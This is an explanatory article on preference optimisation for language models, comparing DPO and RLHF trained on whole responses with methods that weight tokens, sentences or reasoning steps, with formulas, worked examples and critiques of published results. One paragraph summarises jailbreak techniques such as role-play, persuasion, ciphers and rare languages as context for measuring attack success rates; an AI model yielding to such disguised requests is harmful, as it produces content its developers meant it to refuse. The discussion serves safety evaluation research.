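# Component-level and response-level preference optimisation for AI alignment

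## What is the difference between training on parts and training on whole responses?

Preference optimisation methods train a language model on comparisons between better and worse responses. Developers use them late in training, once the model can already predict text and follow instructions, to make its answers more useful and less harmful. The usual form is response-level training, which applies one preference or score to the whole response. Component-level training applies separate preferences, scores or weights to parts of the response, such as a single reasoning step or the final answer. The two can start from the same data and differ by only a few symbols in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so the difference is easiest to see in the mathematics.

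A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a complete response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The product has one factor for each token, so it can be very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training divides credit among the parts of an output, gives a length of about 500 tokens for a response to a school-level mathematics problem. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens.

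### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it, one chosen ($y_w$, for "winning") and one rejected ($y_l$, for "losing"). For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. Each pair records which response won, but not which parts of the rejected response made it worse.

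To turn such verdicts into something a computer can optimise, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, one of the best-known statistical methods for rating items from pairwise comparisons, whose many derivations Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect. Each response has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and the probability that the first beats the second depends on the difference:

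$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and a lead of one point raises the probability to about 73%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this model: preferences are transitive, they do not depend on the annotator, and a single number per response determines them. Real preferences often violate these assumptions. The third matters most here, because a response gets only one score even when its reasoning is sound but its answer is harmful, or its reasoning is muddled but its answer is safe.

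Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a second network, the reward model, on rankings of outputs for about 33,000 prompts, to predict which output a labeller would prefer. Finally, they had the language model answer about 31,000 more prompts and adjusted it towards outputs that scored well. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The last step normally includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Without that penalty, the model can drift into odd text that the reward model scores unreliably.

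*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places the RLHF stage between instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as a correct sum. The newer kind often works at the response level too. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm for it, a response's credit is its score minus the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. Zhang notes that every token in the response receives that same credit.

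### The DPO loss, token by token

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the aim of the last RLHF step, which is to maximise reward minus $\beta$ times the departure from the reference model. That problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

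The ideal model takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by solving for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Because $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the DPO loss:

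$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\big(\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)\big), \qquad \ell(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model under training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model.
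- $\ell(y)$ is the log-ratio of a response, which compares its probability under those two models.
- $\beta$ is a scale; a larger value ties the model more closely to the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function defined above.

Each scaled log-ratio is an implicit reward, which is positive when the trained model assigns the response a higher probability than the reference model does. The difference between the two implicit rewards is the margin, $m$. Training lowers the loss by widening the margin, which can happen because the chosen response becomes more likely, the rejected one becomes less likely, or both.

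The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the log-ratio of a response splits exactly into one term per token:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

DPO adds these terms up with equal weight. The gradient, which gives the direction in which each parameter should move, then has the following form for a single pair:

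$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\, \sigma(-m) \left[ \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t}) \right]$$

The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ stands outside both sums, so it is constant within a pair and varies only from pair to pair. The term $\sigma(-m)$ is near 1 when the model ranks the pair badly wrong and near 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* by writing DPO in token form, where the coefficient is constant across each response, positive for the chosen one and negative for the rejected one.

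The common factor in DPO does not affect every token equally, because the gradients it multiplies differ in size. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient's size at the model's output layer as $2(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model already assigns to the token. A token with probability 0.99 therefore has a gradient of size 0.02, while one with probability 0.5 has a gradient of size 1. Some tokens count for more under DPO because the model assigned them lower probability, whether or not they determined which response was preferred.

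### A worked example

Suppose each response consists of a reasoning trace (the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer) and the answer itself. Let $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose the log-ratios partway through training are as follows.

| | Reasoning | Answer | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Rejected | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

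The margin is $0.1 \times 1.7 = 0.17$, and $\sigma(-0.17)$ is about 0.46. Every token in both responses gets this factor, multiplied by $\beta$ and with the sign reversed for the rejected response. The model has already begun to separate the good answer from the bad one, but it hardly distinguishes the good reasoning from the bad. If the annotator rejected the second response for its reasoning, the model still has most to learn in that part, but the factor is the same as if the answer had been at fault. Swapping the two columns would not change it either, because the calculation uses only the total of 1.7.

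We can also give the parts different weights, say 1.5 for reasoning and 0.5 for the answer, assuming the reasoning was at fault. One way is to put the weights inside the sum. (Dutulescu and colleagues do this for individual tokens, though only in the rejected response and with weights no higher than 1.) The margin becomes $0.1 \times (1.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1.6) = 0.095$, and $\sigma(-0.095)$ is about 0.476. Each token's gradient is also multiplied by the weight of its part, so the factor is 0.71 on reasoning and 0.24 on the answer.

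The other way is to compute a separate DPO loss for each part. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) does this and adds the two losses with weights. The two parts then have separate margins, 0.01 for the reasoning and 0.16 for the answer.

| Loss | Factor on reasoning tokens | Factor on answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Weights inside the sum | 0.71 | 0.24 |
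| Separate weighted losses | 0.75 | 0.23 |

The last two rows diverge as training goes on. If all weights are 1 and the difference on the answer grows from 1.6 to 30 while the difference on the reasoning stays the same, the shared sum gives a margin of 3.01. The factor then falls to about 0.05 for every token, so learning on the reasoning nearly stops because the answer is already well separated. With separate losses, only the answer's factor falls, and the reasoning's factor stays at about 0.50.

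The example assumed that the reasoning was at fault, but a preference pair doesn't identify which part was at fault, so the arithmetic doesn't show that the weights were right. If the answer had been the problem, the same weights would have roughly halved the correction to the answer, where the model needed it.

### What counts as a part

A component is any marked-off part of a response. The smallest is a token, and larger ones include sentences, reasoning steps, the whole reasoning trace and the final answer. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) covers this range with one formula that divides a response into consecutive pieces. One-token pieces give token-level training, longer pieces give coarser feedback, and a single piece containing the whole response gives ordinary DPO. In this sense, response-level training is training on a single component. Some researchers also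 assign credit to turns, the successive replies in a conversation or an agent's task, but a turn is already a whole response, so it is larger than the components discussed here.

Terminology varies between papers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) classes the original DPO as "sentence-level" training, where "sentence" means the whole response. It also describes the trade-offs of each unit size. Training on tokens allows the finest control but adds computation and is sensitive to noise. Training on steps suits mathematics, where one can check each line before reading the next, but a person or program has to decide where each step ends, and the model may optimise individual steps at the expense of the whole solution. Splitting the response into reasoning and answer avoids this boundary problem when the model prints a marker between the two, but it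 is too coarse to single out one bad line in a long reasoning trace.

Parts of an output are easy to confuse with its qualities. Ouyang and colleagues wanted their models to be helpful (to help users with their task), honest (not to fabricate or mislead) and harmless (not to cause physical, psychological or social harm). Each of these qualities can apply to a full response or to a single sentence. Wang and colleagues recount that Anthropic's researchers collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons as separate datasets, and found that a preference model trained on one alone did worse than chance on the other. The datasets separated two qualities, but each comparison covered a complete response, so the training was response-level. Marking every line of a proof right or wrong instead judges many components on one quality. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model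 Training* (2023) divided the signal both ways, using feedback on where an error was and what kind it was.

### The claims for component-level training

The first claim for training on parts is that it corrects faults more precisely. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that a rejected response is rarely entirely wrong. It may contain true facts and correct intermediate sums, and DPO lowers the probability of those along with the mistake. The argument is plausible, but it holds only if the weights fall on the part that was at fault and the resulting change stays in that part, even though the same parameters produce all the tokens.

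Advocates also claim more robust behaviour, but they mean different things by it. Hu and colleagues mean resistance to hostile prompts, while Dutulescu and colleagues mean that performance holds up when a low $\beta$ lets the model move far from its reference. Robustness could also mean good performance on tasks unlike the training data. Evidence that a model is robust in one of these senses is only weak evidence that it is robust in the others.

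The third claim is greater interpretability. Hu and colleagues say their weighting makes alignment more interpretable, and Liu and colleagues claim the same advantage for step-level training. A component weight, the number that sets how strongly a part counts in the loss, is easy to read. Because it is an input to training, it shows what the loss emphasised, and inferring what the model learned requires a further argument.

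The hostile prompts Hu and colleagues mean are called jailbreaks. They get a model to produce content it should refuse, typically by disguising the harmful intent. An attacker may wrap the request in role-play, argue for it persuasively, put it in a cipher, or translate it into a language that was rare in the training data. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful response. If 10 of 200 prompts succeed, the rate is 5%.

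The rate depends on which attacks the testers try, who or what decides whether a response is harmful, and how much of the response is judged. The judge is often a judge model, meaning a language model used to score responses or parts of them. Hu and colleagues count a response as jailbroken if it contains any harmful content, so dangerous detail in the reasoning trace counts even when the final answer is a refusal. A judge that read only the answer would mark the same response as safe. A model that refused every request would score a perfect zero, so the rate means little without a measure of usefulness.

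## Where does the signal for each part come from?

Training on parts needs a score or weight for each token, sentence or step, but a preference pair contains none. People can supply these scores by marking faults in the text. Most later methods avoid that expense and estimate the scores from whole-response preferences, using a reward model, a pair of language models or the gradients of the model being trained.

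### Faults marked by people

The manual approach took its best-known form in Fine-Grained RLHF, which Wu, Hu and colleagues described in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They used ambiguous factual questions, each accompanied by Wikipedia passages relevant to the answer. They fine-tuned T5-large, a small language model by current standards, on 1,000 human-written answers and then had it answer about 3,350 more questions. Fifteen crowd workers, chosen through a qualification test, read one model answer per question and looked for three kinds of error:

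- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, which they highlighted;
- false or unverifiable statements, which they also highlighted;
- missing information, which they recorded for the answer as a whole.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind. The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to every sub-sentence, meaning a stretch of text between commas or semicolons. The factuality model does the same for every sentence, and the completeness model gives one number to the whole answer. They then trained the language model against all three with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for the last step of RLHF. The reward at token $t$ was:

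$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $k$ indexes the kinds of error, and $j$ indexes the $L_k$ parts of the response scored for that kind. $R_k$ is the reward model for kind $k$, and $w_k$ is its weight. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)$ equals 1 at the last token of part $j$ and 0 everywhere else, so each part is scored at its end. In ordinary RLHF, the only score comes at the last token of the response.

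Suppose a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitude. The model replies that it takes longer, then adds in a second sentence that water boils at a lower temperature there. The weights are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for being false. The second gets +0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for being true, and the whole answer gets +0.3 for completeness. A response-level reward model would give the answer a single score, which is −0.35 in the paper's illustration.

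For comparison, the same workers also ranked whole answers, and Wu and colleagues trained a response-level version on those rankings. On 200 test questions, workers preferred the Fine-Grained RLHF answer 61 times (30.5%) and the response-level answer 49 times (24.5%), with ties in the rest. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Fine-Grained RLHF had a clearer lead in completeness, with 19.5% wins and 9.5% losses. Response-level training also made the answers less relevant than they were before reinforcement learning, while Fine-Grained RLHF did not. The evidence that human marks help on this task is therefore stronger for particular faults than for overall quality.

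The three rewards also conflicted. When Wu and colleagues doubled the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences that the factuality model passed fell from 86% to 76%. When they removed the factuality model, the language model tended to answer without drawing on the passages and invented facts. Developers can adjust the weights to get shorter or more thorough answers, but changing the weight on one kind of error also affected the other kinds.

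Wu and colleagues ran a second experiment, on toxic language, that used no new human labels. They gave GPT-2 large prompts known to provoke offensive text and scored its output with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. Each sentence's reward was the toxicity of the text before it minus the toxicity of the text including it. When these rewards are added up over a response, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity. This total equals a response-level reward apart from a constant, so the sentence-level rewards add only information about where the toxicity rose.

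Sentence-level rewards seem to have reduced toxicity more than response-level rewards did. The researchers sampled four continuations of each prompt and averaged the toxicity of the worst one across prompts. This average fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with response-level rewards and to 0.081 with sentence-level rewards. The comparison is imperfect because the sentence-level run used a weaker penalty for departing from the reference model (0.1 against 0.3), and the researchers found that a stronger penalty leaves toxicity higher. But the sentence-level run also produced more fluent text, which a weaker penalty would not explain.

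### What span annotation costs, and whether annotators agree

Marking errors took a worker about six minutes per question and cost about $1.65. Ranking answers took the same time and money, so Wu and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback is no more expensive than preferences. However, six minutes of work produces either marks on one answer or six comparisons among four answers. At $1.65 per question, marking 3,350 questions costs about $5,500. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes. Marking errors also requires someone to decide, for each new task, which kinds of error to look for and how large a piece of text each should cover.

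To measure agreement, Wu and colleagues had two workers annotate the same 300 answers. The workers seldom highlighted exactly the same span, but they usually agreed about the piece of text that contained it:

| Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Does this sub-sentence contain irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text? | 83% |
| Does this sentence contain a false or unverifiable statement? | 92% |
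| Is the answer complete? | 85% |

These raw percentages include some agreement by chance. Workers called 75% of answers incomplete, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. For irrelevance, chance agreement is about 50%, because faulty and clean sub-sentences were almost equally common in the training data. The workers did much better than chance on both, but they could not reliably say where a fault begins and ends. The reward models therefore score whole sub-sentences and sentences. A method that needed people to mark exact token boundaries would have a much noisier signal.

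Wu and colleagues report that workers agreed more on each kind of error than on which of two answers was better, and they attribute this to the more concrete definitions. The reward models' accuracy is weak evidence of the same pattern. The response-level model predicted held-out preferences with 57.2% accuracy, barely above chance, while the completeness model reached 70.9% on its own pairs. But the researchers built the completeness pairs automatically, by comparing each answer with a worker's corrected version, and such labels may be easier to predict. These results come from 15 screened workers on one task, so they suggest only that people can agree about faulty sentences at least as well as about whole answers when given definitions of the faults.

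Even when the annotations are good, the reward model trained on them makes errors, and the language model learns from its rewards. The relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, so about three in ten would receive a reward of the wrong sign. Most of its errors concerned background information, where relevance is hard to judge. A language model can also replace the annotators, as in Step-DPO, which used GPT-4 to pick out key steps in reasoning problems.

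### Scores learned from whole-response preferences

A reward model can also learn to score parts without any labels on the parts. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for short segments, and *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does it for sentences. Both reward models score every part of a response, and a formula combines the scores into one number. Bradley–Terry training then adjusts the part scores to push the chosen response's number above the rejected one's, so the only signal for the part scores is the human preference between whole responses.

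Yin and colleagues divide text into segments using entropy, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next token. Entropy is low in the middle of a familiar phrase, where the next token is easy to predict, and high at the start of a new idea. A new segment begins wherever entropy exceeds a cutoff, set at 1.75 in the main experiments, and segments run to about twenty tokens at most. Qiu and colleagues instead use SaT, a model trained to split text into sentences, because full stops also appear in decimals and code. When they replaced their standard three-layer version of SaT with a one-layer version, the resulting language model won only 39% of comparisons against the one produced with the standard version. A nine-layer version brought no real gain and took 20% longer.

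Yin and colleagues combine the scores by taking the plain average over the $n$ segments $c_1, \dots, c_n$:

$$e(x, y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r(c_i \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

They chose the average because the preferred responses in their data seemed better throughout, and they warn that other data may need another formula. For example, an average would work badly for a safety dataset if one dangerous sentence were enough to make the whole response unacceptable.

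Qiu and colleagues define a sentence's score as the change it makes to a running score, much as in the toxicity experiment, and then take a weighted sum:

$$\hat r(c_i) = r(x, c_1, \dots, c_i) - r(x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}), \qquad r(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \hat r(c_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j}}$$

The vector $q$ summarises the complete response and $k_i$ summarises the text up to the end of sentence $i$, so the weight is larger where the two match. The reward model learns both during training. Suppose the running score starts at 0 and goes to 0.6, 0.5 and 1.1 over three sentences. The sentence scores are the changes at each step, 0.6, −0.1 and 0.6. The weights are essential to the method because, with equal weights of 1, these scores add up to the final running score of 1.1, and the method becomes response-level training. With weights of 0.2, 0.1 and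 0.7, the total is 0.53.

Once the reward model is ready, reinforcement learning uses its part scores directly. Qiu and colleagues assign each sentence's weighted reward to its last token. Yin and colleagues first correct for position, because the average and spread of segment scores change over the course of a response. They predict the average and the spread by fitting a line for each against the logarithm of the segment's position, then subtract the predicted average from the score and divide by the predicted spread. They then split each segment's reward equally among its tokens.

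Yin and colleagues compared four units of reward, starting from Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. They tested on the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a judge model compares answers with those of a fixed GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below correct for length because judge models tend to favour long answers.

| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
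|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.9% | 25.1% |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 31.3% |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% |

Segment-level training also scored higher than response-level training on Llama-3-8B, by 25.1% to 21.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and by 30.4% to 18.7% on Arena-Hard. But smaller units did not always help, since sentences and tokens each did worse than whole responses on one of the benchmarks. The segment method also needed the position correction. Without any correction, it scored 19.6% on AlpacaEval 2, well below response-level training. Some of the advantage therefore comes from rescaling the rewards carefully, which a developer could get wrong even with well-chosen segments.

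Qiu and colleagues tested their sentence-level reward model on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. It reached 80.7%, against 78.0% for a response-level model and 76.4% for a token-level one. The 2.7-point gain over the response-level model is an average over four categories, and most of it came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 81.8% to 88.9%. On safety, accuracy rose only from 77.0% to 77.2%. When they used the reward models to train a 3-billion-parameter language model, the version trained with sentence-level rewards won 58.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons against the version trained with response-level rewards. After correction for length, the win rate was 51.4%, which is hard to tell from an even split on 805 prompts.

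Sentence rewards did well in one paper and poorly in the other, but the papers implemented them differently. Yin and colleagues split sentences at punctuation marks, including commas, while Qiu and colleagues used a trained splitter. Qiu and colleagues also tried a simpler version that scored sentences directly and averaged the scores, which also did worse than response-level training. How the text is split and the scores are combined seems to matter as much as the size of the unit.

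Both papers also tried scoring the parts with an ordinary response-level reward model, without success. Phi3-mini trained this way scored 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, worse than with no further training, and the full sentence-level method of Qiu and colleagues beat their version of this approach in 76.5% of comparisons. A reward model trained only on complete responses gives unreliable scores to unfinished ones. Perspective did work on partial text in the toxicity experiment, perhaps because a paragraph can be toxic before it is finished, whereas an unfinished answer can't yet be judged complete or correct.

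### Token weights from already trained models

The methods so far need a reward model and reinforcement learning. Developers can avoid both by placing token weights inside the DPO sum, as in the earlier worked example. The margin becomes:

$$m = \beta \left( \sum_t a_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} - \sum_t b_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})} \right)$$

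Here $a_t$ weights the tokens of the chosen response and $b_t$ those of the rejected one; in ordinary DPO they all equal 1.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, obtain the weights from two contrasting models, $\pi^+$ with good habits and $\pi^-$ with bad ones. A token that $\pi^+$ finds much more likely than $\pi^-$ does is probably a desirable one. They tried three ways of making the pair:

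- Prompting: the same model receives an instruction to be harmless or an instruction to be harmful.
- Fine-tuning: one copy learns to imitate the chosen responses and another the rejected ones.
- DPO: one copy trains on the preference pairs as they stand, and another on the pairs with the labels swapped.

The weights then follow from the ratio of the two models' probabilities:

$$a_t = \exp\big(\text{clamp}(s_t, -0.5, 1.5)\big), \qquad b_t = \exp\big(-\text{clamp}(s_t, -0.5, 1.5)\big), \qquad s_t = \log \frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^-(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

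The clamp replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit, so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate. If $\pi^+$ gives a token a probability of 0.4 and $\pi^-$ gives it 0.2, the token's weight is 2 in a chosen response and 0.5 in a rejected one. Weights can range from about 0.6 to 4.5 in chosen responses and from about 0.2 to 1.6 in rejected ones. (The full loss also subtracts a correction for drift from the reference model, which had little effect on the results.)

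Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on a safety dataset, gave it harmful requests and used the classifier Llama Guard to judge its replies. DPO produced safe replies 74.4% of the time. TIS-DPO reached 75.9% with a pair of prompted models, 89.6% with a fine-tuned pair and 96.7% with a DPO-trained pair. Helpfulness scores barely changed. On a second dataset, the prompted version scored slightly below DPO, so the approach depends on how much the two models differ.

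Building the contrasting models takes two training runs before the main one, so the full method uses about three times as much computation as DPO. For a fair comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained DPO for three epochs (passes through the data) instead of one. That raised DPO's share of safe replies to 79.8%, far below their method's 96.7%, so extra computation explains only a small part of the gain.

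The control experiments are less conclusive about whether the weights fall on the right tokens. The share of safe replies fell to 74.9%, about the level of DPO, when every weight was set to 1, and to 21% when the weights were random. But the random weights ranged from −0.5 to 1.5, and a negative weight trains the model in the wrong direction. The drop to 21% may therefore be due more to the negative weights than to emphasising the wrong tokens. A better test would shuffle the real weights among the tokens of each response.

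The estimated weights also contain a systematic error. In long responses, both chosen and rejected, they drift upwards with position regardless of content. Liu and colleagues countered this by multiplying each weight by 0.995 for every preceding token, which leaves a token at position 500 with about 8% of its original weight. The share of safe replies rose slightly, to 97.9%, so the method can evidently tolerate large errors late in a response, at least on this test. It also tolerated labelling errors better than DPO. When the researchers swapped the labels on 20% of the pairs, the share of safe replies fell by 3.5 points under TIS-DPO and 9.2 points under DPO.

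Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, need only one earlier model. They run DPO once and compare the result, $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$, with its reference model. Each token's implicit reward then sets its weight in a second run, which trains on the same pairs:

$$\hat r_t = \beta' \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad a_t = 1 + \alpha \hat r_t, \qquad b_t = 1 - \alpha \hat r_t$$

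Here $\beta'$ is the scale from the first run, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the first run guides the second. If the first run made a token more likely, the token gets more weight in a chosen response and less in a rejected one.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with one set of preference labels, TGDPO won 43.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.7% for DPO, and 34.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 30.4%. The largest gain on AlpacaEval 2 was 6.2 points, on a 3-billion-parameter model. DPO did better in one case, with a win rate of 46.3% compared with 45.0% on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, using a different set of labels. Zhu and colleagues also trained both methods until the loss stopped falling. DPO dropped to 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2, close to the model's starting score, while TGDPO stayed at 43.9%. They did not compare TGDPO with DPO given the combined computation of both runs.

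It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the weights. For the Llama-3-8B result above, $\alpha$ was 0.5 and $\beta'$ was 0.01. A token whose probability doubled in the first run therefore gets a weight of about 1.003 in a chosen response. A weight of 1.5 would require a log-ratio of 100. With weights so close to 1, the loss should behave almost like DPO's at the same $\beta$ of 0.1. Yet DPO with that $\beta$ scored 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2, nine points below TGDPO. The published formula doesn't account for a gap that large, so some other difference between the runs may have contributed.

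Zhu and colleagues also tested TGDPO with token rewards from a weaker DPO model, which scored 34.8% compared with 41.7% for the better one. TGDPO's own score hardly changed (42.8% compared with 43.9%). They conclude that the method is robust to the quality of its signal, but the result would be the same if the exact token rewards mattered little.

### Importance estimated from gradients

A gradient can also measure how much the output depends on each token. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces TI-DPO, which uses gradients to look for pivotal tokens. The paper gives the example of medical advice, where writing "safe" instead of "risk" can reverse the meaning of a response.

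A language model turns every token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the network then processes. TI-DPO computes how the log-probability of each token in the response would change if one nudged the embedding $e_i$ of token $i$, and averages the result over the response's $T$ tokens. Since the token log-probabilities add up to that of the whole response, a single gradient divided by $T$ gives this average. The importance $I_i$ is the sum of the absolute values of that average, which the last formula rescales to lie between 0 and 1:

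$$\bar G_i = \frac{\nabla_{e_i} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{T}, \qquad I_i = \lVert \bar G_i \rVert_1, \qquad w_i = \frac{I_i - \min I}{\max I - \min I}$$

The weights go inside the DPO sum, as in TIS-DPO. The least important token gets a weight of 0, so training ignores it in that pair. Computing the scores takes only one extra backward pass per response, and no second model is needed to produce the weights.

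TI-DPO also adds a triplet loss, which pulls the implicit rewards of a third response, generated by the model, towards those of the chosen response and away from those of the rejected one. Yang and colleagues report that TI-DPO was more accurate than the other methods they compared on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and IFEval, which tests whether it follows instructions. They also report that both the weights and the triplet loss were necessary, so comparing DPO with the complete method can't isolate the effect of the weights.

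The main difficulty is that the gradient measures how strongly a token influences the model's predictions, and a token can do that without making the response better or worse. Yang and colleagues start from the sensitivity of the reward, but their final formula keeps only the trained model's log-probability and treats the reference model as fixed. The reference model's parameters are fixed, but changing a token would still change its predictions. At the start of training, the importance scores are not zero, even though the two models are identical and the implicit reward is therefore zero for every token. The weights are also unsigned, so they can't distinguish helpful tokens from harmful ones, which TIS-DPO is designed to do.

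Yang and colleagues present a theorem that their loss is lower than DPO's. It relies on the weighted margin being larger, on average, than the unweighted one. Since no weight exceeds 1, weighting can increase a positive margin only if the low weights fall mainly on tokens that were reducing it, and the gradient formula doesn't guarantee that. Even if their loss were lower, that would not by itself mean a better model, because the two losses are different functions.

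### Sources of the signal compared

Only the human marks add new information about where a fault lies. With two exceptions, the reward models and DPO variants below derive their signal for each part from preferences between whole responses. The prompted version of TIS-DPO instead relies on what the model already associates with words such as "harmful", and TI-DPO takes its weights from the model's own predictions.

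| Method | What supplies the signal | Size of component | Extra cost | How errors enter training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Grained RLHF | Crowd workers, through three reward models | Sub-sentence, sentence or whole response | About six minutes and $1.65 per answer | Misclassified parts receive a reward of the wrong sign |
| Segment-level reward model | Whole-response preferences | Up to about 20 tokens | A reward model and reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF | Badly scaled scores distort the reward, and a score may help predict the winner without locating the fault |
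| Sentence-level reward model | Whole-response preferences | Sentence | The same, plus a sentence splitter | Poor splitting or poor sentence weights misdirect the reward |
| TIS-DPO | Two contrasting language models | Token | About three times the computation of DPO, or less with prompted models | Biases such as drift with position multiply a token's gradient, by up to 4.5 |
| TGDPO | An earlier DPO run | Token | One additional DPO run | The second run reinforces mistakes from the first |
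| TI-DPO | Gradients of the model under training | Token | A backward pass for the weights and a third response for the triplet loss | Influential but blameless tokens get high weights, and faulty tokens with little influence get weights near 0 |

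## Can whole-response comparisons reveal which part was at fault?

A single comparison cannot locate a fault, but thousands might if the same kind of fault recurs in rejected responses that otherwise have little in common. The best argument for response-level training is therefore that ordinary DPO may already assign credit to the parts of a response, in which case extra weights on those parts would add little.

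### Reading DPO token by token

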